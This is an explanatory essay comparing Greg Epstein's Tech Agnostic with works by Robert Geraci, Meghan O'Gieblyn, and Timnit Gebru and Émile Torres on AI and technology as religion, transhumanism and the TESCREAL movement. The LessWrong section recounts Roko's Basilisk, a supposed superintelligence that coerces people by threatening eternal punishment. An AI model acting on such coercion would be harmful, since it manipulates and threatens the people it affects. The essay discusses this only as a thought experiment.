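# Greg Epstein's Tech Agnostic compared with other accounts of AI and technology as religion

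## Epstein's claim that tech is a religion, and the interviews behind it

People have long compared technology with religion, and artificial intelligence (AI) provides new examples. Some engineers speak of building a god, and some researchers warn that AI may kill everyone. In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg M. Epstein argues that "tech" has become the most powerful religion in the world and needs a reformation. Three other works study related subjects using different methods. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) is based on fieldwork and a comparison of texts. Meghan O'Gieblyn wrote *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) as a former believer. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the history of a movement in a 2024 paper.

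Epstein is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, serving as clergy for students who have no religion. In *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?*, he recalls training for five years as a secular humanist rabbi. He later spent about a decade building the Humanist Hub, a congregation for atheists and agnostics.

### A working definition, and the word "tech"

Epstein defines religion as the combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. This is a functional definition, which identifies religion by what it does for people, so it doesn't require gods or anything supernatural. Epstein acknowledges that he uses a Western, Christian-centred idea of religion, because Christians had the power to make their own faith the model for everyone else's.

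Epstein also gives a stricter definition from the Catholic theologian John Haught, who describes religion as a search for reassurance in the face of fate, death and guilt, especially through the sense of being carried away by an ultimate and inexhaustibly mysterious reality. In the introduction, Epstein's only argument that tech meets this definition is a rhetorical question suggesting that the internet carries people off into another dimension. That is mostly a play on the word "dimension". Haught meant something beyond the everyday world, and a social media feed is part of everyday life.

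Epstein uses "tech" to mean the Silicon Valley digital industry together with its culture, beliefs and daily habits. He doesn't object to technology in general, which he thinks is as old as humanity and traces back to midwifery. The word "tech" came into wide use only in the 1980s, with the personal computer, and he points out that English has "technologies" but no "techs". He treats AI as interchangeable with tech for the book's purposes. He also thinks "industry" is too narrow a word, since every industry now runs on tech. When he asked the economist Jason Furman how big tech is, Furman replied that a share of GDP would leave out how General Motors and the corner store use it.

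Epstein's argument uses "tech" in a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense includes everyone with a smartphone, which is how he gets to billions of followers. Most of the theology, however, comes from a narrower group of people in and around Silicon Valley who expect machines to become gods. The argument often relies on both senses at once, even though a person can check a phone all day without sharing any of those expectations.

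In his introduction, Epstein asks himself whether he means the claim literally or as one very long metaphor, and answers "Yes." When Justin Hendrix interviewed him for *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024), he explained the joke by saying that it is both. He said tech isn't a religion in the way that a church with federal paperwork is one, but he invites people to look at it as a religion and see what they notice. His answer combines the claim that tech fits the definition of a religion with the claim that people can usefully apply to tech the scepticism they already apply to religions they don't belong to. The second claim could hold up even if tech didn't fit the definition.

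### Beliefs, practices and reform

One of the book's three parts covers beliefs, with a chapter on theology and another on doctrine. Epstein explained the distinction in a podcast interview, Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024). Theology is a tradition's grand narrative, and doctrines are its followers' specific beliefs. He said tech has the hockey-stick graph and the invisible hand of the market where Christians have the cross. In his account, tech's heaven is a glorious and very distant future, which he connects with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Its hell includes AI doom, the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. His example, a 10 percent chance of extinction this century, comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation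 to decide how to do the most good. He compares such warnings with preaching about hell because both move people to follow whoever offers a way out.

The part on practices starts with hierarchy. Preston Gralla, in a review of *Tech Agnostic*, repeats the figures Epstein uses there: more than 83 percent of tech executives are white, 80 percent are men, and white men hold 93 percent of venture capital dollars. The next chapter is on ritual. Here the phone is the altar, and Epstein says people genuflect to it a couple of hundred times a day on average. (His own count, in the introduction, was 532 openings in a week, or about 76 a day.)

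For the chapter on apocalypse, Epstein spent two days with the privacy researcher Chris Gilliard in Detroit, a city with thousands of surveillance cameras. Epstein told Hendrix that Gilliard had concluded that the tech apocalypse has already arrived and is unevenly distributed. Epstein therefore uses "apocalypse" to mean harm to particular people now as well as the end of the world. The last part of the book, on reform, profiles critics whom Epstein calls apostates, heretics and humanists, and ends with a technological "congregation" that he came across in his research.

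### What nearly 200 interviews can show

Epstein conducted nearly 200 interviews for the book, with venture capitalists, gig workers, engineers, psychotherapists, clergy and historians, among others, and he profiles many of the people he interviewed. He told Hendrix that basically every chapter has the story of someone who embodies both how tech became a religion and how to resist its worst impulses, and that he could have finished two or three years earlier without this storytelling. By that account, he chose people to profile because they illustrate his argument.

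Epstein's most literal example of tech as a religion relies little on interviews. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, set up a church called Way of the Future in 2015. In *AI god* (2017), Olivia Solon reported from state filings that it was a nonprofit religious corporation whose mission was to bring about a godhead based on AI and to worship it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from the book, Epstein says he tried many times between 2018 and 2021 to reach Levandowski and never got a reply. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) dates the church's dissolution to the end of 2020, and The Independent reported that its $175,172 went to the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund. Levandowski revived the church in November 2023. He estimated that the new congregation had a "couple thousand people", a figure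 that Gizmodo took from Bloomberg.

Filings of this kind are good evidence that a legal body existed and had a creed, but not that it had worshippers. Epstein recognises that people who imagine such gods may be half joking, and he responds with the example of Lincoln Cannon, who is plainly serious. Cannon is the leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism, transhumanism being the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. He told Epstein that in his mind the resurrection of the dead is "the same thing" as the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms life beyond recognition. Cannon also founded a company in Utah that sells health supplements, and he regards the pills as a way of merging himself and his customers with technology. When they spoke he was 48, the age at which his father died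 of cancer. Epstein, whose own father also died of cancer, writes about Cannon's pills with some sympathy.

Interviews can reveal connections that a questionnaire would probably miss, such as those between Cannon's father's death, his pill business and a doctrine of resurrection. But Cannon already had a religion, and he found a place for technology inside it. His case is evidence that a Mormon can read the singularity as the fulfilment of Mormon teaching, but it doesn't show that tech is a religion of its own. Levandowski did found a new religion around AI, but it was an eccentric one, and Epstein himself calls him a ridiculous character. Epstein's thesis depends much more on secular engineers and ordinary users who would deny being religious.

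Epstein thinks he has found some of them on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. A user there called Roko imagined that current work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at most or all intellectual work, would lead to a superintelligent machine. The machine would forever punish anyone who had heard of it and failed to help create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, eventually banned the subject and said that it had done real psychological damage to at least some readers. Epstein considers the story, known as "Roko's Basilisk", a larger and more influential attempt to organise a community of belief than Way of the Future. That is a stretch, because fear of a thought experiment doesn't make its readers a congregation, even if some evidently suffered over it, and Yudkowsky was trying to get rid of it.

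Epstein chose whom to interview, so his interviews can't show how common these beliefs are, however many he conducted. Measuring that would take something like a survey of a random sample of engineers. Newer reporting, such as Sam Kestenbaum's November 2026 article in *Harper's* on emerging AI religions, adds evidence that such beliefs exist but doesn't show how common they are either. The notice for a discussion of his work, Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), also gives a figure from OpenAI of more than 70 million requests about religion each week. That figure counts requests to a chatbot, presumably mostly about older religions, rather than people who treat technology as a religion.

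### The forerunners of the 1990s

Epstein acknowledges in his introduction that the idea isn't new, and he reviews earlier work on it. Neil Postman, a media critic, argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Americans had largely moved their faith from religion to technology. He also saw an awkward difference between the two, because technologies work. Planes fly, and penicillin cures people. In 1994 the historian David Nye described a "technological sublime", the awe and even terror that Americans had felt before bridges, skyscrapers, the atomic bomb and the Apollo rockets. David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced the wish for perfection through machines back to antiquity, and hoped people would learn to give up its otherworldly side.

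Others in that decade were also writing about computer scientists. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich began fieldwork in late 1993 at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, among researchers who were trying to create artificial life inside computers. Almost all of them were atheists or had no religion. One told him that science played the role of religion in his life, and many thought of themselves as gods over the worlds they simulated. In 1997 the theologians Harvey Cox and Anne Foerst discussed a prediction by Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, that humanity would soon create a computerised form of life as far above people as people are above lifeless chemistry. They classed this as eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world and what follows it.

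Epstein claims that his subject is new because his predecessors wrote about the religion of technology, while he writes about the religion of tech, which he likens to a splinter group that went on to conquer the world. This distinction works for Postman, Nye and Noble, but less well for Helmreich or for Cox and Foerst, who wrote about people already discussing new life and last things in front of a computer screen. Helmreich's scientist may even support Epstein's thesis better than Levandowski or Cannon, since he was a secular researcher with no church to promote. Epstein adds the most when he describes a world where most people carry a networked computer all day, which the 1990s writers could not have done. Much of the value of that addition depends on whether the daily habits of phone users are religious in any useful sense. His introduction does not mention Geraci, O'Gieblyn, Gebru or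 Torres.

### Capitalism, sport and the phone

Many of the people Epstein interviewed objected that tech is just a part of capitalism, and that capitalism is the real religion. The first of his two answers, in the introduction, is that technology is much older than capitalism, since the ancient world had aqueducts and spears. But this answer applies to technology in general, and Epstein has just explained that his subject is tech, which grew up in the 1980s in one of the most capitalist places on earth.

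His other answer is that "tech ate capitalism", so all capitalism is now tech capitalism. He said this to the Center for Humane Technology right after conceding that of course he was talking about capitalism. But if the two have merged, we can't use the definition to tell which of them is the religion. The symbols he picked don't separate them either, because the hockey stick is a chart of business growth and the invisible hand is Adam Smith's. Capitalism alone doesn't explain the talk of resurrection and machine gods. Those beliefs are the best reason for treating tech as a separate case, and they belong to the narrow sense of "religion".

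Epstein grants that the University of Texas football team might count as a religion, but calls it a minor to middling cult because it affects few people or only a small part of their lives. Tech's wider reach shows that it matters more than football, but doesn't make it a religion, just as electricity's reach doesn't make electricity one. His point about how much of people's lives is affected is stronger, since the working definition requires institutions, identity and values together, and tech is involved in most parts of a day. But the definition also requires that people bind themselves together and find meaning, and Foerst, one of his interviewees, hesitated over this. She told him in 2022 that she didn't dispute that tech is a religion, but called it "not a particularly satisfying" one.

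The sharpest disagreement was about phones. Daniel Barcay, who co-hosts the Center for Humane Technology's podcast with Aza Raskin, said that prayer is contemplative, whereas his phone leads him into a string of clicks. Raskin then told Epstein that he wasn't convinced, because checking a phone is a compulsion, and even in religion proper people can perform a ritual compulsively. Epstein replied that the two states may not be so different. Life is stressful and the body prepares for a fight that never comes, he said, and both prayer and scrolling let people dissociate from that for a while.

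That reply is too broad, because if relieving stress were enough to make something a ritual, having a drink would be one too. A Catholic who genuflects can say what the gesture means and expects other worshippers to mean the same by it, which isn't true of someone checking for new messages. Raskin made the more promising suggestion that people who scroll let the feed do some of the work of deciding what matters, which religions also do. Epstein didn't take this up, and went back to tech gods and visions of heaven. This is a particular problem for him because he writes in the introduction that religious practices have always seemed to him more important than beliefs, yet his evidence that tech is a religion is stronger for beliefs than for practices.

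### Reform, and what it would involve

Epstein wants to reform tech, not abolish it. He admits that he doesn't know what would replace it, and he told Hendrix that he isn't trying to get rid of Christianity or Hinduism either. He asks individuals to be tech agnostics, who use the technology but withhold belief in its large promises and threats until there is evidence. He is an atheist about traditional gods but an agnostic about tech, because some of its prophecies may come true. When an interviewer for *Publishers Weekly* suggested that an agnostic is someone who can't decide, he said he used to think so too, until he met the writer Lesley Hazleton, who finds joy in admitting that not everything is knowable.

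Reviewers liked Epstein's agnostic attitude better than his proposals. Mike Goodwin (2024), reviewing *Tech Agnostic* for a Presbyterian magazine, was sympathetic to the thesis. Erhardt Graeff, in *Tech Agnostic book review*, found the religious lens useful and the case for agnosticism convincing. He wrote that he would call himself a tech agnostic, but he learned nothing new about tech's ethical pitfalls and thought an essay could have made the main argument. Gralla accepted the diagnosis but called the remedies "bland, vague, and toothless". Epstein recommends flatter hierarchies in tech companies, for instance, without saying how to achieve them. Gralla sees tech as a hard-nosed business that only strict regulation and determined prosecutors will restrain.

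The two men agree more than the review suggests. In the interview with Hendrix, Epstein called for guardrails, "real regulations" and breaking up the biggest powers in tech. He didn't name a law or company to start with, so the charge of vagueness stands, but he isn't relying on good intentions alone. The hosts at the Center for Humane Technology were concerned instead about his skepticism. Epstein told them there wasn't sufficient evidence that AI would transform everything. After he left the conversation, Raskin said he had been a little too dismissive of what the technology can do, and Barcay agreed. Epstein's kind of agnostic has to keep revisiting that judgement as the systems improve, or his agnosticism becomes disbelief.

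Since the book's publication, he has mostly pursued the persuasive side of the programme. In April 2025 he sat on a panel about AI and religion at Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025). He has also taken up a role at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. According to the center's profile, *Greg M. Epstein*, he will work with academics, journalists and people in popular culture to promote critical thinking and interfaith dialogue about AI.

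## Comparing AI predictions with Christian and Jewish belief: Geraci and O'Gieblyn

Epstein looks for religion across all of tech, from venture capital to the phone. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, and the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn focus more narrowly on predictions that machines will soon outthink people and that people will escape death by joining them. Both conclude that these predictions repeat Jewish and Christian teaching about the end of the world.

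Most of the predictions come from Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made them in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google in 2012, brought them to a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The steps of the comparison

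Geraci (2008) first set out his argument in full in *Apocalyptic AI*, an article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*. He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He uses "Apocalyptic AI", also the title of his 2010 book, to mean popular science writing that promises escape from the body into a perfected machine world. In a later summary, *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) list four elements, adding a divided universe as the first.

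Geraci's ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and the Jewish works 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he discusses the modern books with page references. The ancient writers divided the world between God and the forces of evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body and value the mind.

The division leads to alienation. In the ancient texts, evil makes good people suffer. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is that people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death.

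The new world comes next, and both versions treat it as imminent and certain. In the ancient version God has planned it, while Kurzweil relies on evolution and on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. He treats Moore's law as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially, so the singularity has to arrive. Intelligent machines then spread through space and turn dead matter into thought, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire".

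Because sin taints human beings, the last step is for the saved to receive glorified, angelic bodies before they enter God's kingdom. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions, people instead "upload" their minds by copying the brain's pattern into a machine. The dead also return, as simulations so exact that both men would count them as the same people. Geraci also finds a match in the order of events. Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem, and Moravec expects a comfortable, Eden-like life on earth before machines replace biology.

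The AI predictions closely match Christian and Jewish belief at the end of the story, where people rise from the dead and live forever, but match it less closely at the beginning. The religious story begins with a conflict between good and evil, while the AI story begins with one between mind and body, which isn't a moral division because failings such as forgetting aren't sins. Revelation ends with a judgement of the wicked, and the nearest equivalent that Geraci quotes from Moravec is a forecast that antisocial software would sell poorly.

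### Why the texts might be alike

Geraci thinks AI predictions resemble Christian and Jewish belief because they inherited ideas from it, and his best evidence is a contrast with Japan. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, as everything does. If computers alone made people dream of leaving the body, Japanese engineers should have had that dream as readily as Americans. This is a good argument that religious background matters, although the two countries also differ in many other ways.

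Shared human fears could explain much of the rest. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, traces both hopes and fears about AI to anxiety. Geraci's recent writing on the *Epic of Gilgamesh* gives her some support, because the poem includes a quest for immortality and is far older than any Jewish or Christian apocalypse. Wanting to live forever is therefore weak evidence of a Christian inheritance. The whole sequence, from a ruined world through an imminent turning point to new bodies, is better evidence.

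But the critic decides what goes into the sequence. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci and on much the same traditions and arrives at six steps, including a period of tribulation and a rescue. Thelot's rescuer is the AI researcher, whereas Geraci's is evolution. With that much freedom, a determined reader could fit many stories to Revelation. Geraci partly guards against this by giving page references and reporting authors who don't fit, such as Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The critic's selection can also leave things out. Syed Mustafa Ali objected in the same symposium that Geraci had missed the history and politics of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson called the criticism powerful.

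Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are true, but argues that they matter either way because they shape how the public and governments think about robots.

### Fieldwork, prestige and money

For his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online world whose users live through avatars. He spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon and asked Moravec for a meeting, but Moravec replied that he was too busy making it happen to talk about it. A colleague suggested turning up at Moravec's workplace at 11 p.m., which Geraci thought rude. He told the story in 2026 on the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, in the episode "Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci."

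Geraci knows the movement's founder mainly through his books. Geraci believes that Moravec, who wasn't a Christian, used biblical allusions on purpose, and that Kurzweil, who has spoken to Unitarian Universalist groups, was comfortable with the parallel. If so, some of the likeness between AI predictions and religious belief is a choice of style. An atheist may borrow the language of Revelation to reach American readers without inheriting the belief.

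According to his publisher, Geraci found that Apocalyptic AI had become the "ideology of choice" for online gamers such as those in Second Life. Neither his interviews with devotees nor Epstein's interviews can establish how common a belief is, but Geraci's can show that some people already treated a life on screen as a step towards leaving the body.

Geraci argues that promises of salvation give popular science books a cultural authority that technical papers lack, and that these books reach journalists, companies and officials and supply reasons to fund robotics. He points to United States government reports that took up the ideas, the founding of Singularity University in California, and Kurzweil's fame. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in 2009, and that year the Tribeca Film Festival chose a documentary about him as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions. The publisher also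 names the National Science Foundation among the funders whose priorities the movement influenced. The publicity is easy to document, but the effect on grants is harder to isolate because governments also have military and industrial reasons to fund robots.

Geraci has since become more willing to judge. He told Hunger for Wholeness that he is undecided about superintelligence but finds universal abundance harder to believe in. Moravec had predicted that everyone would own shares in the robot companies and live on the income. Geraci could follow Moravec's reasoning about uploaded minds, but he couldn't see why the owner of a robot company would hand over the shares. He favours regulation. In the second half of the conversation, *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, he described his new book on the risk of human extinction, *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026).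 He said that writing it made him a moral philosopher for the first time in his scholarship.

### From Bible school to Kurzweil

O'Gieblyn draws her evidence from her own life. Her evangelical parents schooled her at home and taught her that God made the world in six days. At 18 she entered the Moody Bible Institute, planning to become a missionary. She told On the Media's *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology* that her teachers stressed predestination, the Calvinist doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save them. She couldn't accept that people would suffer in hell without having had a choice. In her second year she read *The Brothers Karamazov*, and her doubts about how a good God could allow evil became serious. She left after that year and came to call herself an atheist.

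In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) writes that she most missed the story her school had taught her about history. The school divided history into "dispensations", successive stages in which God reveals his truth. It taught that the present was the second-to-last stage and that Christ's return would open the final one. In 2006, when she was working as a cocktail waitress in Chicago, a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil divided evolution into epochs. He believed that humanity was in the fifth, as its intelligence began to merge with technology, and that the singularity was close. She carried the book everywhere in her backpack and worried that people would see her with it.

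Within months O'Gieblyn was absorbed in transhumanist websites. She read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation built by their descendants, and wondered whether Christ was the programmer's avatar. She searched the prophets in her old study Bible for signs of the computer revolution, and considered praying to whoever was outside the simulation.

Geraci can show by comparing texts that Kurzweil's story has the shape of an apocalypse, but not how it affected readers. O'Gieblyn can report that it affected her in the same way as the older Christian story, down to the secrecy and the searching for signs. But she was much more likely than most readers to take it that way. We can't tell from her account how Kurzweil's book affected people who had never heard of a dispensation, or how many of his readers believed him.

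A further difficulty is that O'Gieblyn's accounts of when she noticed the likeness between transhumanism and Christianity seem to conflict. In the 2017 essay, she recalls connecting the singularity with biblical prophecy at the height of her obsession. But she told On the Media and The Nation (*The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism*, 2024) that she took a long time to see the likeness, because most transhumanists were atheists and traced their ideas to the Enlightenment. The accounts can be reconciled if she first took the likeness as a sign that prophecy was coming true, and only later as a sign that transhumanists had borrowed from Christianity.

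Moody taught O'Gieblyn that the world would get worse until God destroyed it and rescued the faithful, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep getting better. She told The Nation that techno-optimists like him resemble a rival Christian tradition, whose members hope to build something like the promised kingdom on earth. She carried over from her schooling the idea that history has stages and is about to reach its goal, but not the particular doctrine.

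### The line from Dante to Kurzweil

O'Gieblyn then looked into how one belief might have led to the other. The word "transhuman" entered English in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change in Dante's flesh as he rises into heaven. Most Christians have expected God to bring about the resurrection, but O'Gieblyn traces the ideas of a minority who thought people could do it themselves. Roger Bacon, a 13th-century friar, tried to make an elixir that would mimic the effects of resurrection. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the late 19th century, argued that humans could direct their own evolution and raise the dead through knowledge and shared labour.

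Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, proposed in 1949 that a worldwide network of machines would merge human minds until they reached an "Omega Point" and joined God. His friend Julian Huxley, a British eugenicist and secular humanist, removed the theology and called the result "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture. Californian technologists who called themselves extropians took up such ideas in the late 1980s, and Kurzweil popularized them.

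O'Gieblyn's strongest link is between Teilhard and Huxley, who knew each other and exchanged ideas. She told The Nation that Teilhard probably got the word "transhuman" from Dante, but that was a guess. Geraci dates Huxley's first writing about science as humanity's rescuer to the 1920s, after the First World War, so Huxley had taken up the idea well before Teilhard's 1949 proposal. O'Gieblyn also calls Teilhard's Omega Point an obvious precursor of the singularity. It came first and looks similar, but that doesn't show that Kurzweil took anything from it.

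O'Gieblyn's most striking parallel lies outside this line. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern of ripples in a river, which persists as the water changes. Origen of Alexandria, an early Christian theologian, used much the same image to explain how the dead could rise after their bodies had rotted. O'Gieblyn considers it obvious that transhumanists weren't reading the church fathers. If she is right, the shared image counts against inheritance. Anyone who hopes to outlast the body has to name something that survives it, and a pattern is a natural candidate.

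### Minds as software, algorithms as God

O'Gieblyn offers another explanation in *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, which is that old theology returns through metaphors. People have compared the mind to a mill, to hydraulics and to a telephone exchange. In the 1940s and 1950s researchers modelled machines on the brain, and soon afterwards they described the brain as a machine. The comparison appealed to scientists partly because it let them discuss thinking without mentioning the soul. But software can move from one computer to another. If the mind is software, it too seems able to leave its body, and "information" takes the place of the soul. Chicago Review of Books (2021) quotes her warning that "the metaphor easily slides into literalism."

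This claim is more precise than a general likeness between two stories because it identifies where the argument goes wrong. A useful comparison between brains and computers doesn't establish that anyone can copy a mind out of a brain. The claim is weaker as evidence of Christian influence. O'Gieblyn herself told The Nation that dividing mind from body is a deep human bias, present in children and in cultures all over the world. If so, engineers could have arrived at the division without theology.

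O'Gieblyn's comparison of algorithms with Calvin's God comes from the classroom, where professors told her that God's ways were higher than hers when she objected that a doctrine seemed unjust. In the Book of Job, Job asks why he is suffering, and God tells him, in effect, that his mind is too small for the answer. She told On the Media that she heard the same reply when critics objected to deep-learning systems in courts, medicine and finance. Even the designers couldn't explain how the systems reached their conclusions, and defenders answered that the machines had more data and could understand the world in ways people can't. She named her chatbot Geneva, which a reviewer for the California Review of Books read as a deliberate irony about Calvin's city.

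The comparison describes the people who defend the machines better than it describes the machines themselves. Job could not check God's record, but a hospital can compare an algorithm's predictions with what happened to its patients. O'Gieblyn's complaint holds when nobody makes that check, or when the person the system judged never sees the result.

### A question for Kurzweil

Epstein, Geraci and O'Gieblyn have all dealt with Kurzweil, in different ways. Geraci works from Kurzweil's books, which call his work a "spiritual quest" and discuss the need for a new religion. The alienation in Geraci's scheme suggests that Kurzweil should think full meaning has to wait for the singularity if forgetting and dying spoil ordinary life.

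O'Gieblyn lived by that conclusion for a while. Her days had lost their structure without a story that led somewhere, and Kurzweil gave her a new story. She became disenchanted partly because transhumanist writers couldn't promise that an uploaded copy would experience anything, and she saw no point in living forever without experience. Years later Kurzweil emailed her to say he liked her essay. By her account, he wrote that religious people describe the transcendent in premodern metaphors, while he uses technological ones. She took him to mean that he and religious people were all describing the same thing.

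In the autumn of 2024, Epstein asked Kurzweil whether life hadn't been meaningful up until now. Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that Kurzweil looked at him quizzically and answered, "Maybe life's been somewhat meaningful." That answer is milder than the view in Next Big Idea Club's *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, where Epstein writes that Kurzweil's singularity implies that life hasn't been meaningful so far. An interviewer can draw out a qualification that a reader of the books would have to infer, but a single offhand sentence, reported only by Epstein, is weak evidence.

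Grief explains part of Kurzweil's hope without any theology. He has kept his dead father's music, letters and diaries in a storage unit and has used them to make a chatbot. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil said in 2024 that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life for every year they lived. If he dies before then, he plans to leave instructions for robots to sort through his own belongings. LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* gives his date for that medical advance as around 2032. O'Gieblyn grew up among pastors who kept announcing new dates for Christ's return, and she might see a similarity in Kurzweil's revision.

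Epstein agrees with Geraci and O'Gieblyn that engineers with no religion are repeating religious hopes about death and a world to come. But Geraci and O'Gieblyn write mostly about visionaries and their readers, whereas Epstein includes phone users. He asks in his introduction whether heavy users like himself are the new step in evolution that Moravec predicted. He also gives practice more weight than belief. Geraci's four elements are all beliefs, and so is most of what O'Gieblyn recognised in Kurzweil, although her months of carrying his book around look more like devotion than anything Epstein reports about phones. Epstein also asks believers to reform their faith from within, which neither Geraci nor O'Gieblyn does. Geraci mainly described Apocalyptic AI until his recent turn to regulation and ethics, and O'Gieblyn mainly questions it, urging people to remember that they are choosing these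 technologies and needn't treat them as fate.

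## Tracing the movement behind AGI: Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

O'Gieblyn traced an idea from Dante to Kurzweil. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace a movement, following its members and money into the companies that are trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres published their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They had coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

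The letters stand for seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper section by section and describes them along these lines:

- Transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits, comes first. Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- Extropianism, organised in 1988, was a libertarian form of transhumanism that expected intelligence, order and lifespans to grow without limit.
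- Singularitarianism holds that the singularity is coming and that people should help it along.
- Cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived in 2010, extends the project to the whole universe. People merged with machines would settle it and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism is the community around LessWrong. It tries to improve human reasoning, and many members concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
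- Effective altruism began with global poverty, and many of its leaders later turned to AI and the far future.
- Longtermism makes that future a moral priority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, living in computer simulations.

The seven ideologies in TESCREAL are not all distinct. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism.

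### The same people and the same money

The movements share some of the same people. Eliezer Yudkowsky was an active extropian in the 1990s. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, where he later employed Goertzel, and in 2009 he started LessWrong. Bostrom, also an extropian, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist thought.

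The TESCREAL movements and the companies building AGI also share funders. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute. After the 2010 Singularity Summit, Demis Hassabis approached Thiel at his California mansion and secured early funding for DeepMind. Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism.

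Links like these are good evidence of contact, and sometimes of influence. The best example is Altman's statement, quoted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Grants are weaker evidence. Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, yet Yudkowsky now wants the kind of research DeepMind does to stop. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI.

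Crary (2026) argues in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that longtermism came before effective altruism. In her account, effective altruism grew out of discussions about AGI and owed its skill at fundraising to its AI connections. If she is right, the acronym lists its last two ideologies in the wrong order, but effective altruism is tied even more closely to AGI than Gebru and Torres suggest.

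### Descent from eugenics

The paper's central claim is that much of the motive for building AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics of the 20th century. Eugenics aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, wanted gifted people to marry one another. Eugenics became coercive in the United States, where from 1909 to 1979 California sterilised people it judged unfit. Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They argue that a second wave, which includes transhumanism, began late in the 20th century, when new genetic technologies let people imagine improvement as a personal choice.

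Some of their evidence is about the movement's origins. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he popularised "transhumanism". The more damaging evidence is about what later members wrote and did. Globaia cites messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the supposed tendency of less intelligent people to have more children, among the threats to humanity's existence. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system that scored people partly on IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that the system took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

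This is a reason to be wary of letting these people decide what a better human would be. It doesn't make a treatment for ageing wrong, because a sound idea can have a shameful origin, and a doctor who offers the treatment to any patient who asks isn't doing what California did. Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, sexism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, but a mailing list from 1996 can't establish that about engineers in 2024, most of whom never read it.

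Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, traces the movement to a second source, 19th-century Russian Cosmism. Nikolai Fedorov, the Orthodox ascetic in O'Gieblyn's history, belonged to that tradition, so the movement's origins are partly religious.

### Utopia and the untestable machine

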